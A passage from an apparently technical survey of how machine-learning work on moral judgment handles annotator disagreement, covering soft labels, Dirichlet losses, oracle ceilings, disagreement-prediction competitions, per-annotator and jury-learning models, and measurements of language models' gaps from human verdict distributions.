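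A model trained on majority labels can still pick up some of the disagreement, because it sees many similar items whose labels differ. Suppose the training data contain a thousand broken promises, each of which 60% of the public considers wrong. With five annotators per item, the majority label will be "wrong" for about 68% of the items, and a model that can't tell these items apart will learn a probability of 0.68. With 101 annotators per item, it will learn 0.98. Larger panels therefore identify the majority view more reliably, but their majority labels reveal less about the minority. Soft labels average about 0.6 whatever the size of the panel.

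### Telling ignorance from a predicted split

If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5, it may have failed to interpret the scenario, or it may have interpreted it well and predicted that people would be evenly divided. A developer might collect more training data in the first case, but in the second might want the model to report the disagreement to users.

Lourie and colleagues separate the predicted vote shares from the model's confidence in them by having the model predict a range of possible shares instead of a single set. The model outputs a positive number *αⱼ* for each verdict, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of shares is. The predicted share for a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the α's. A larger sum means the model is more confident.

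With two verdicts, α values of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict a share of 0.5. Every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible under (1, 1), and the standard deviation is 0.29. The standard deviation is 0.05 under (50, 50), so the model predicts a close split with high confidence.

Training uses the probability that the model gave to the votes that annotators actually cast, known as the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

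P(votes) = (N! / ΠYⱼ!) × (Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)) × Π(Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ))

*Yⱼ* is the number of votes for verdict *j*, *N* is the total number of votes, and *A* is the sum of the α's. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and Π means multiplying over the verdicts. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. (The published paper misprints the factorials in the first bracket, but they don't affect training because they don't depend on α.)

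| Model's output | Probability of three votes for "wrong" and two against | Probability of five votes for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 17% | 17% |
| (50, 50) | 31% | 3% |

The confident prediction does better than (1, 1) if the vote is close and much worse if it is unanimous. If a model can't predict which will happen, (1, 1) is safer. Ordinary training on vote counts doesn't offer this choice, because a plain probability of 0.5 gives the close vote 31% and the unanimous vote 3%, just as the confident prediction does.

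This only works with several votes per item. With a single vote, both outputs give "wrong" a probability of one half, so the model can't learn when to be confident. The method therefore wouldn't work for the many rules in Social Chemistry 101 that only one worker rated.

Lourie and colleagues say that their method separates controversy from the model's own uncertainty. The method lets the model express the two separately, but their main scores can be calculated from the predicted shares alone, so they don't test whether the model is less confident about the anecdotes it misunderstands.

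### The highest score anyone could get

Perfect accuracy isn't a sensible target when the gold label depends on who happened to comment. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimate the score of an imaginary oracle that knows, for every anecdote, exactly what share of the community would give each verdict. It doesn't know which members of the community actually commented. They call the estimate BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus, and calculate it in four steps:

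1. Fit a Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all the anecdotes, which describes how divided the community typically is.
2. For each anecdote, add its own votes to the fitted α's. The result is a Dirichlet distribution over what the community's true shares might be.
3. Draw one set of shares per anecdote from these distributions, treat them as the oracle's predictions, and score them against the real votes.
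4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

Suppose the first step had given (1, 1). Adding the promise's three votes for "wrong" and two against gives (4, 3). Under that distribution, there is a 66% chance that most of the community would say "wrong". The gold label is "wrong", so the oracle's top verdict would match it in only 66% of the draws.

The test set results use macro F1, the average of each verdict's F1 score, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

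| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (BEST) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Humans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, trained on majority labels | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, trained with the Dirichlet loss | 0.30 | 0.78 |

People normally give their own verdict, and those who hold a minority view get the item wrong. The oracle always gives the most popular verdict, so it can score higher than any individual without having better moral judgment. A human score of 0.49 therefore doesn't mean that people are bad at moral judgment.

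The oracle's 0.71 partly reflects how few people voted. On an act that splits the community 60/40, more voters would make the oracle more likely to match the majority label, but its average cross-entropy against the soft label would stay at 0.67. Cross-entropy is therefore the better measure of how divided the community is. On the anecdotes, BEST estimates the oracle's cross-entropy at 0.74, compared with 1.03 for the Dirichlet model.

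The models were much closer to the oracle on the pairs of actions than on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues suggest that understanding a long story was a bigger obstacle than learning basic moral judgments. This is plausible for models from 2018 and 2019, and newer models may do much better on the stories.

### What eight comments can estimate

BEST assumes that votes are independent and that the number of votes on an anecdote is unrelated to the verdict. Both assumptions are doubtful on a forum. Comments appear below the reply form, so anyone can read them before voting. Lourie and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring replies to other comments, but someone replying directly to the post may still have read a persuasive comment first. An outrageous story may also attract more commenters than a mild one.

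If early comments sway later ones, the soft label partly reflects how that thread happened to develop, and the same anecdote might get a different split of votes if someone posted it again. The ceiling would then be too high for a model that reads only the anecdote, because the text doesn't show who would comment first. Lourie and colleagues tested BEST in three simulations, where its error was at most 3.1%, but the descriptions of those simulations don't mention voters who influence one another.

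Eight votes also give a poor estimate even when they are independent. If the community splits 60/40 on an act, eight random voters will tie 23% of the time, and the minority will lead another 17% of the time. Rare verdicts often get no votes. If 9% of people think nobody was in the wrong, there is a 47% chance that none of the eight will say so.

These errors do less harm in training than in testing. In training, they largely cancel out over thousands of similar items, so the model can still learn that about 60% of people condemn a given kind of act. In a test, a model that correctly predicts 60% for one anecdote may be scored against a recorded share of 38%.

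### Whether keeping all the votes helped

Lourie and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on four kinds of target. The "counts" target treats every vote as a separate training example, so an anecdote with 800 comments has a hundred times the influence of one with eight. Soft labels give each anecdote equal weight. The table shows cross-entropy on the development set, where lower is better.

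| Training target | BERT, anecdotes | RoBERTa, anecdotes | BERT, pairs | RoBERTa, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Soft label | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| Counts | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |

Soft labels and the Dirichlet loss slightly beat majority labels in every column. On the anecdotes, they closed about 5% of the gap between RoBERTa and the oracle. Soft labels and counts are mathematically equivalent on the pairs, because every training pair has the same number of votes, yet BERT's scores differ by 0.004. That difference is a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance, and most of the gains over majority labels are at least twice as large.

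Training on vote counts did not help RoBERTa on the anecdotes. Its cross-entropy was slightly worse than with majority labels, and its macro F1 fell from 0.278 to 0.239. Lourie and colleagues suspect this is because the Dirichlet loss gives more weight to anecdotes with many votes, and they think evening out the weights might help.

Soft labels had an inconsistent effect on F1, raising RoBERTa's score on the anecdotes from 0.278 to 0.346 but lowering BERT's from 0.218 to 0.212. This isn't surprising, since F1 depends only on the top verdict and doesn't measure how well a model predicts the size of the minority.

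Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, found similarly mixed results on three other datasets: the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a set of Reddit posts labelled for similar moral concerns, and a set of arguments labelled for the human values behind them. None of the annotators gave a verdict on anyone's conduct.

The study compared RoBERTa models trained on majority labels with a version trained on soft labels. It used total variation to measure the distance between predicted and recorded shares. For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between the two shares.

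| Dataset | Distance, majority labels | Distance, soft labels | F1, majority labels | F1, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | 0.134 | 0.122 | 0.639 | 0.634 |
| Reddit posts | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Tweets | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.828 | 0.821 |

Soft labels brought the model's predictions closer to the annotators' distributions but slightly lowered F1. On a second measure of distance, soft labels did worse than majority labels on the Reddit posts and tweets. They also made the model too uncertain about Reddit posts on which the annotators agreed. A model trained this way to give moral advice could present a clear case as controversial.

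Keeping all the votes sometimes lowered performance. Falk and Lapesa also trained Flan-T5, a model that writes its answers as text, by showing it each item several times with a different annotator's labels. Its F1 on the Reddit posts was 0.495, compared with 0.643 when they trained it on majority labels. It did better on the tweets and Reddit posts when they asked it to write how many annotators out of 30 would choose each label, though majority labels still gave a slightly higher F1 on the Reddit posts.

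### Competitions in predicting disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements competitions tested distributional training on a wider range of tasks, none of which involved judging whether an act was wrong. The first, in 2021, combined text and image datasets and drew few entries. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, in which 30 teams predicted how annotators had labelled texts for hate speech, misogyny, abuse or offensiveness.

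The top two teams trained on soft labels, but some of the worst teams did too, so soft labels alone were not enough to win. The seven best teams published no papers, so it is hard to tell what else they did.

The organisers also checked the single label that each of the 14 best systems gave. On the most evenly split items, it was wrong 46% of the time, almost as often as a coin toss would have been. This is weak evidence that the systems were poor, because one more annotator could often have reversed the label counted as correct, and the organisers had broken ties at random.

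The 2023 competition ranked teams by cross-entropy. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can produce strange rankings. Suppose 90% of annotators call an act wrong. A model that predicts 100% is closer than one that predicts 70%, but its cross-entropy is worse, at 2.76 compared with 0.44, and would be infinite without a cap. A perfect prediction also scores 0.69 on an evenly split item and 0.33 on a 90/10 item, so scores from datasets with different amounts of disagreement aren't comparable.

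Rizzi and colleagues prefer the Manhattan distance for yes-or-no labels. It gives the two models 0.2 and 0.4, and gives every perfect match zero. The 2025 competition adopted it for labels without an order. But when panels are small, this measure rewards overconfidence on fairly clear items. If 90% of the public condemns an act and five random people judge it, a model that predicts 90% will have an average distance of 0.24, while a model that predicts 100% will have an average distance of only 0.20, because all five annotators usually agree. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its average is lowest when a model predicts the true share. Subtracting the entropy of the recorded votes from cross-entropy would keep this advantage and still give every perfect match zero.

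For ratings on a scale, the 2025 organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones. If everyone rates an act 5 out of 5, this distance is 1 for a model that predicts all 4s and 4 for a model that predicts all 1s, while the Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

The 2025 tasks were irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. On irony, the best system had an average distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. Some of the remaining distance must be sampling noise, since most items had only a few annotators. If people split 60/40 on an item, a prediction of exactly 60/40 would still be an average distance of 0.33 from the votes of a panel of five.

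Leonardelli and colleagues report that the top three systems in the 2025 competition predicted each annotator's answer and added the answers up, rather than predicting the distribution directly. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, from the second-place team, still describes direct training on distributions as promising. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether predicting individual answers would work for new annotators.

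### What the shares leave out

A soft label can hide which groups disagree, as one of the 2023 datasets shows. Six people labelled tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK and three, the control group, were not. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants had called the tweet hateful and the control group had not. The soft label for these tweets is 0.5, so a model trained on it would learn only that people are evenly divided.

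A soft label can hide shared moral outlooks in the same way. To look for such outlooks, Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 additional workers judge 20 pairs of actions and tested whether a small number of hidden traits could explain the answers. The traits explained very little. This is only weak evidence that people lack consistent moral outlooks, because random pairing produced some very odd choices. For one pair in the dataset, workers had to decide whether it is less ethical to be hurt that a friend had an abortion or to make a roommate pay for food. The same test can't be run on the anecdotes, because Scruples records how many commenters gave each verdict but not who they were.

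## Models that predict individual annotators

A dataset with one row for every answer shows who disagreed, which a soft label of 0.6 does not. Developers can train a model on those rows to predict what each annotator would say about a new act, then count the predicted votes. For the cancelled promise, an annotator-level model would give five predicted answers instead of a single verdict or percentage.

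### Weak and strong perspectivism

The argument for these models comes from perspectivism. In an early paper, Basile asked dataset makers to publish individual annotations and to account for disagreement when testing models. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) divides perspectivism into weak and strong forms. Weak perspectivists collect answers from many people but may then combine them into one label, by a weighted vote or even a group discussion. Strong perspectivists keep all the answers when they train or test a model. The easiest way is to copy each item into the training data once for every answer, as Lourie and colleagues did with their "counts" target.

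The weak form requires very little. ETHICS arguably meets it, since several people judged each item, even though ETHICS used their votes to discard contested items. Most of the dispute is therefore about the strong form.

Cabitza and colleagues argue that a majority label can reflect the views of hardly any of the people who produced it. In one of their examples, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. But if each radiologist had independently misread one image in seven, the best match with the majority would also be about 89%, and the majority would be more accurate than any single radiologist. The argument is more convincing for questions where there is some reason to think the dissenters were not mistaken.

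They also acknowledge that strong perspectivism needs more annotators, that many training methods are designed for one label per item, and that a model is harder to test without a single correct answer. Like Plank, they treat how to separate real disagreement from error as an open problem, and they ask when it is possible at all.

### One shared model with an output for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compares three ways to build a model that predicts each annotator's labels. In its main dataset, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 social media posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. All three designs use BERT, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers.

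- The ensemble trains a separate copy of BERT on each annotator's labels.
- The multi-label model has one BERT and a final layer with 18 yes-or-no outputs.
- The multi-task model has one BERT and 18 small classifiers, called heads, one for each annotator.

The last two learn from all the data at once. Their training loss adds up the errors on the answers that exist:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(pⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢⱼ)

Here *xᵢ* is an item, *yᵢⱼ* is annotator *j*'s answer to it, *pⱼ* is the output for that annotator, and ℓ is normally cross-entropy. The inner sum covers only the annotators who judged the item. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes a family of models in these terms. If an annotator never saw the promise, that item has no direct effect on the annotator's head, but it still improves the shared part that the head uses.

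| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on annotators' own labels | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted majority labels better than a model trained on those labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent because different people judge different items. Suppose a case about a broken promise goes to three annotators who care most about promises, and a nearly identical case goes to a group who mostly care about consequences. The two cases get opposite labels, although no annotator contradicted themselves. A model that learns each person's answers separately avoids this noise.

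The advantage is small, though, and didn't appear everywhere. On a second dataset, where 82 annotators labelled emotions in Reddit posts, the multi-task model did worse than the majority-label model on four of six emotions. The table also omits the ordinary model's score on annotators' own labels, so the 63.2 doesn't show that 18 heads do better than one prediction for everybody.

Developers can also use the predicted votes to estimate how much annotators will disagree about an item. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured the spread of these votes by multiplying the share of "yes" votes by the share of "no" votes, which gives 0.24 for a three-to-two split and can't exceed 0.25. This measure tracked real disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. But a model they trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so a developer who only wants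 to flag contested items doesn't need to model individual annotators.

### Two experiments on moral tweets

Ren and colleagues applied the idea to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. They trained a separate model for each of the corpus's five pairs of moral concerns. The model for care, for example, predicts whether an annotator would label a tweet as care, harm or neither.

They added what they call an Annotator Layer to BERT. In its simpler, bias-only version, the shared model gives each label a score, and the layer adds three fixed numbers for the annotator. A standard function, softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities. With invented numbers:

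| | Care | Harm | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores for the tweet | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Probabilities without the layer | 39% | 14% | 47% |
| This annotator's fixed numbers | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Probabilities with the layer | 60% | 13% | 27% |

The predicted label changes from "neither" to "care". The second version, a linear transformation, gives each annotator 771 numbers instead of three. The model multiplies these by the features it finds in the text, so the adjustment can differ from tweet to tweet.

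Ren and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary BERT on individual annotators' labels. They put all of a tweet's labels in either the training data or the test data, so each model was tested on new tweets labeled by annotators it had seen in training. For each concern, the table gives ordinary BERT's macro F1 and the points that each version of the layer added, starting with the concern that gained most.

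| Concern | Ordinary BERT | Gain from the bias-only layer | Gain from the linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +10.2 |

This fills the gap in the hate speech study, because ordinary BERT must give every annotator the same prediction. Knowing the annotator's identity clearly helps.

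Ren and colleagues' method does not help to produce one label per tweet. When they averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the bias-only version matched majority labels about as well as BERT trained on those labels, and the linear version did much worse. They acknowledge that their method offers no good way to make aggregate predictions, which many applications need. They attribute this to gaps in the data. Some groups of annotators labelled no tweets in common, so the average includes predictions for annotators on topics they never saw.

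In *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, Álvarez and Araque (2024) used six of the corpus's seven topics. They first trained a separate BERT for each annotator on each topic, with F1 scores from 13.5 to 83.6. The lowest score was for an annotator who had labelled only 94 tweets on that topic. They then trained another BERT to predict the majority label from each tweet and the labels that the annotator models predicted for it.

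| Topic | BERT with the tweet alone | BERT with the predicted labels added |
|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 64.7 | 88.7 |
| Black Lives Matter | 85.5 | 95.8 |
| Baltimore protests | 42.6 | 76.3 |
| Hate speech | 15.8 | 66.0 |
| 2016 US election | 61.1 | 88.2 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 55.7 | 86.4 |

These gains look too good. On the hate speech tweets, none of the three annotator models scored above 15.5, and a model that always answered "non-moral" would have scored about 12 if there were six possible labels. Predictions this weak should not be enough to reach 66. One possible explanation is leakage, since Álvarez and Araque describe no split between training and test tweets. If the annotator models had already trained on the tweets in question, their predictions could partly repeat the votes that decided the majority label. The baseline may also have trained badly on this topic.

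Even without leakage, the experiment would show only that individual labels help to predict the majority. Álvarez and Araque concede that scoring against an aggregate label fits poorly with perspectivism. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in most perspectivist papers, which still test against majority or average labels, partly because models usually give one output and researchers lack other ways to judge it.

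### Moral views or labelling habits

Ren and colleagues conclude that annotators' perspectives are learnable features of the data, not noise. But an annotator can be predictable without having a distinctive moral view. If someone marks every borderline tweet as "neither", a model can learn that habit from a simple count of their labels.

The bias-only layer can learn only habits of this kind, because it adds the same three numbers whatever the tweet is about. Of the six annotators in the earlier example, four condemned broken promises and deception, while E and F condemned acts that left people worse off. All six called four of the eight acts wrong, so a bias-only layer would give them the same numbers and miss the disagreement.

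Yet this layer accounts for 4.2 of the 10.2 points that Ren and colleagues gained. When they replaced its learned numbers with each annotator's label frequencies, relative to the average, they got similar scores. They argue that the learned numbers still capture something more, because the numbers differ in size from the frequencies. This difference is weak evidence if it doesn't improve the predictions.

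The other six points need an adjustment that depends on the text, as capturing a moral outlook would, but they could also come from differences between topics. In Álvarez and Araque's counts, about 58% of majority labels on the hate speech tweets are "non-moral", compared with 8% for Hurricane Sandy, and different people labelled the two topics. An annotator's identity therefore gives some information about which tweets that person was given. BERT can often identify the topic from the text, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the published scores don't separate the effect of topic from that of moral outlook.

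Comparing annotators who saw similar tweets reduces the problem, and Ren and colleagues compared four. Two of them favoured the harm label when judging care and harm, but on fairness, one favoured "neither" and the other did the opposite. This is evidence against the idea that each annotator is simply strict or generous with every label. The two could still have read "fairness" in the guidelines differently, and Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or values to check against.

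A better test would leave a whole kind of act out of the training data. Researchers could train a model on E's answers about promises to friends, then have it predict E's answers about promises to employers. If it still beat a model given only how often E says "wrong", that would be good evidence that E has an outlook that carries over to new cases.

### How much one person's answers can show

The test would need many answers from each person, which crowdsourced datasets rarely have. If someone has judged 20 acts, the share they called wrong estimates their general strictness with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If only four of those acts were broken promises, the standard error for the share of broken promises they consider wrong is about 25 points. Estimating a person's views on particular kinds of acts therefore takes many more answers than estimating their general strictness.

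Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues ran into this problem with the emotion data, where 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set and some had never used a particular emotion label. When they kept only the 53 most active annotators, the multi-task model went from scoring lower on four of the six emotions to scoring higher on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

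One way to work with little data per person is to group annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains for each group instead of each person, and reports better results than both majority-vote and individual models, with fewer resources. However, an unusual annotator may be put in the nearest group, and the model may then miss what is distinctive about their answers. Another option is to choose more carefully which items people label. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few labels per person on highly controversial texts were enough to beat a general model. For moral data, this would mean asking everyone about the cancelled promise and not about an unprovoked assault, since everyone's answer about the assault is already known.

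### Careless and prejudiced annotators

High accuracy in predicting individual annotators' labels is not evidence that the labels were sincere. An annotator-level model learns to reproduce bad answers as well as good ones. An annotator who always clicks "not wrong" is easy to predict, so careless workers of this kind can raise the model's average score.

One reply is that many minority answers are reasonable. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) had an expert review 100 posts on which annotators disagreed about sexism, and the expert found the minority label valid in 69% of them. Some of the disagreements were about compliments, such as comparing women to delicate flowers, which people can reasonably see as either kind or sexist. But a label counted as valid if somebody could justify it, whether or not the annotator had that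 reason, so a random click would often count as valid too. And if the remaining 31% were mostly noise, a model trained on every label would learn many mistakes.

Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist methods will have limited use until researchers can check annotation quality without discarding disagreement. They suggest using control items with clear answers and repeated questions.

Attention checks don't remove prejudice, because a bigoted annotator may be careful and consistent. Perspectivism aims to preserve legitimate differences, so somebody has to decide which ones are legitimate. Fleisig and colleagues complain that this boundary usually goes unstated. They give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". In the case of the promise, "wrong" and "not wrong" both seem to fall inside the boundary. In the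 case of an attack on a Roma family, most dataset makers would put one answer outside it, and they should state that boundary so that readers can dispute it.

The opposite danger is that developers quietly drop dissenters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using only the best-performing heads when data are scarce, but they also warn that reweighting annotators just to match the majority more closely could marginalise minority views even further than majority voting does. Whether selecting heads is safe depends on whether "best" means most accurate at predicting their own annotators or closest to the majority, because a head that often departs from the majority may be an accurate model of a dissenter.

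### The same promise before two juries

Many systems have to give a single answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted votes decide that answer. Its model learned from 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts a person's rating by combining information about the comment, the individual annotator and groups the annotator belongs to, defined by traits such as gender or political affiliation.

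The developer specifies the characteristics of twelve jurors. The system then draws matching annotators at random, predicts each one's answer, and takes the majority answer, or the average for ratings. It repeats this with many new juries and returns the median jury's verdict, along with the share of juries that would have decided differently.

Suppose a moral dataset records whether its annotators look after a relative, and the model predicts that 30% of carers and 70% of everyone else would call cancelling on the friend wrong.

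| | Jury with 3 carers and 9 others | Jury with 9 carers and 3 others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected votes for "wrong" | 7.2 of 12 | 4.8 of 12 |
| Sampled juries that say "wrong" | 68% | 14% |
| Sampled juries that tie | 18% | 18% |
| Sampled juries that say "not wrong" | 14% | 68% |
| Verdict | wrong | not wrong |

Both columns use the same annotators, answers and trained model, and differ only in the developer's list of seats. Gordon and colleagues also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. In the first jury, replacing three non-carers with carers makes the expected vote a tie, and replacing a fourth reverses the decision.

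This is more informative than a gold label, which reflects the views of whoever happened to do the labeling. In the toxicity data, 74% of those annotators were White. When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, the 16 usable designs had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors, and the resulting decisions differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of those differences may come from the new model rather than the new juries, because the comparison changed both.

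The predictions missed annotators' real ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only people's groups missed by 0.81, so about two thirds of the overall gain came from information about the individual. Fleisig and colleagues similarly warn that perspectivist work often assumes demographics explain disagreement when they explain only part of it. The result also matters for the carers, because a jury chosen by group will include many people who don't hold the group's typical view.

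But most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so much of what the model learned about them may have been how harshly they rate. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each annotator greatly improved predictions. Their comparisons don't show how much better the full model is than this adjustment.

### Who chooses the jury

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the developer is making a normative decision. The software can predict that nine carers would excuse the cancelled promise, but not whether carers should have nine seats. Someone could argue that carers understand family obligations best, or that people who have been let down on moving day understand the harm best. Gordon and colleagues also allow the jury to change with the topic, such as seating more women for comments about women, so the developer has to decide who should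 be seated for each topic. A developer who already has a verdict in mind could try different juries until one reaches it.

Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of options from "democratic", where everyone's view counts, to "expert-driven", where some people's knowledge counts for more. They would ask doctors for medical labels and all members of a community for labels about its norms, and they count lived experience as a kind of expertise. They don't say where moral judgments belong on this range, and the answer may differ between cases. They mainly ask dataset makers to choose openly, because a stated rule is easier to contest than a default majority vote.

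A jury of predicted annotators can't deliberate, just as the annotators behind a majority label couldn't. Modelling annotators' personal views also threatens their anonymity, especially when there are few of them, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn.

A personalised model could give each user the verdict that people like them would give. The same system might then tell the person who cancelled that it was fine and tell the friend that it was wrong. Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalisation changes the normative problem without removing it, because someone still has to decide when a system should tell people what they already believe.

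They also point out that people who prefer different answers may want compatible things. Someone who thinks promises matter most and someone who puts family first could both accept advice to ring the friend early and find another helper. A system that writes its own answers could offer this advice without choosing between their verdicts.

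## Tests of language models on contested cases

Most tests of moral judgment in language models still mark each answer right or wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate models' moral competence. In 52 of them, researchers compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, which came from crowdworkers in some papers and from experts in others. Only 10 judged whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning that it fell within acceptable moral bounds even if it didn't match a particular answer. In 28, researchers checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. (A paper could do more than one of these.)

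Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, no attainable ground truth exists to compare a model with. They would hold a model to the standards that people in a pluralistic society hold each other to: its verdicts should stay within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They also say that nobody has yet tested the first of these standards, which is hard to reconcile with their own count of ten papers on reasonableness.

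Testing for reasonableness requires someone to decide where the acceptable range ends. Another approach avoids that decision by keeping all the human votes and measuring how much a model's answers differ from them.

### Asking a model as often as people answered

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* takes this approach with 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked ten language models, all released by early 2025, whether the conduct in each dilemma was acceptable. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 1 so that a model could give different answers to the same prompt.

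They then calculated a gap for each dilemma:

gap = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable"|

If 40% of commenters accept cancelling on the friend and a model accepts it in 28 of 32 tries, the gap is |0.40 − 0.875|, or about 0.48. For yes-or-no questions, this gap equals the total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance used in the competitions on predicting disagreement.

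The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a panel in which a randomly chosen model gave each answer. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. Even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time on these dilemmas, and according to an earlier preprint, that verdict was usually "acceptable".

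The researchers conclude that models match people when people agree and fail to capture the range of views when they don't. The gaps of some very simple models help show how much of this pattern the measure itself would produce. The researchers sorted the dilemmas by consensus into five groups of almost equal size. The table gives the approximate gap in each group for three invented models.

| Share of people on the majority side | Always gives the majority answer | Answers at random, half and half | Knows the exact human shares and answers 32 times |
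|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

(The third column ignores sampling noise.)

A model that always gives the majority answer has a gap equal to the minority's share, so its gap rises as people become more divided. Its average gap is 0.25, the same as for the GPT models and for a model that answers by coin flip. The average is therefore nearly useless for telling a model that always knows the majority view from one that knows nothing about morality, but breaking the gap down by level of consensus clearly separates them.

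The last column shows that even knowing the population's exact split would leave some gap, because a sample of 32 answers rarely matches that split exactly. The gap would be larger for a second group of people. For two samples of 32 from an evenly split population, the difference in shares has a standard deviation of √(0.25/32 + 0.25/32) = 0.125 and an average size of about 0.10. That is well below 0.34, so sampling noise can't explain most of the gap on divided cases.

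The GPT models did better on those cases than a model with a single fixed verdict, whose gap would be at least 0.45. A gap of 0.34 on an evenly split dilemma means giving one verdict 84% of the time. But if 0.34 holds for the whole of the most divided fifth, the GPT models must have averaged between 0.20 and 0.23 on the other four fifths, where always giving the majority answer would have averaged 0.20. This weakens the claim that models match people on the clearer cases.

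### Rewritten posts and missing verdicts

The models judged rewritten versions of the posts that commenters had judged. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post as a neutral retelling, and the researchers kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that it never recognised as coming from the forum. They did this because models may have memorised some threads and, on the original posts, tended to side with the narrator even when more than 90% of commenters didn't. The rewriting largely removed that tendency. In a check with 100 people, readers of the two versions gave similar answers to factual questions about the story, but the researchers didn't collect new moral verdicts from people on the rewrites.

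Models' verdicts can depend a good deal on how a conflict is narrated. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models on 2,939 posts from the same forum. Verdicts changed 7.5% of the time when a trivial detail was changed or a sentence was added or removed, about as often as when the models judged an unchanged post again. They changed 24.3% of the time when the same conflict was retold from a different point of view. If people respond to narration in a similar way, part of the gap in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* comes from comparing verdicts on two different tellings.

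The researchers also kept only two of the forum's five verdicts. They say these two account for 98.6% of comments, but in Scruples the other three made up about 16% of judgments, and it isn't clear why the figures differ so much. Dropping the other three excludes commenters who blamed nobody, though they would presumably have called the narrator's conduct acceptable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept all five verdicts and found that models changed their answers most readily when they had blamed nobody.

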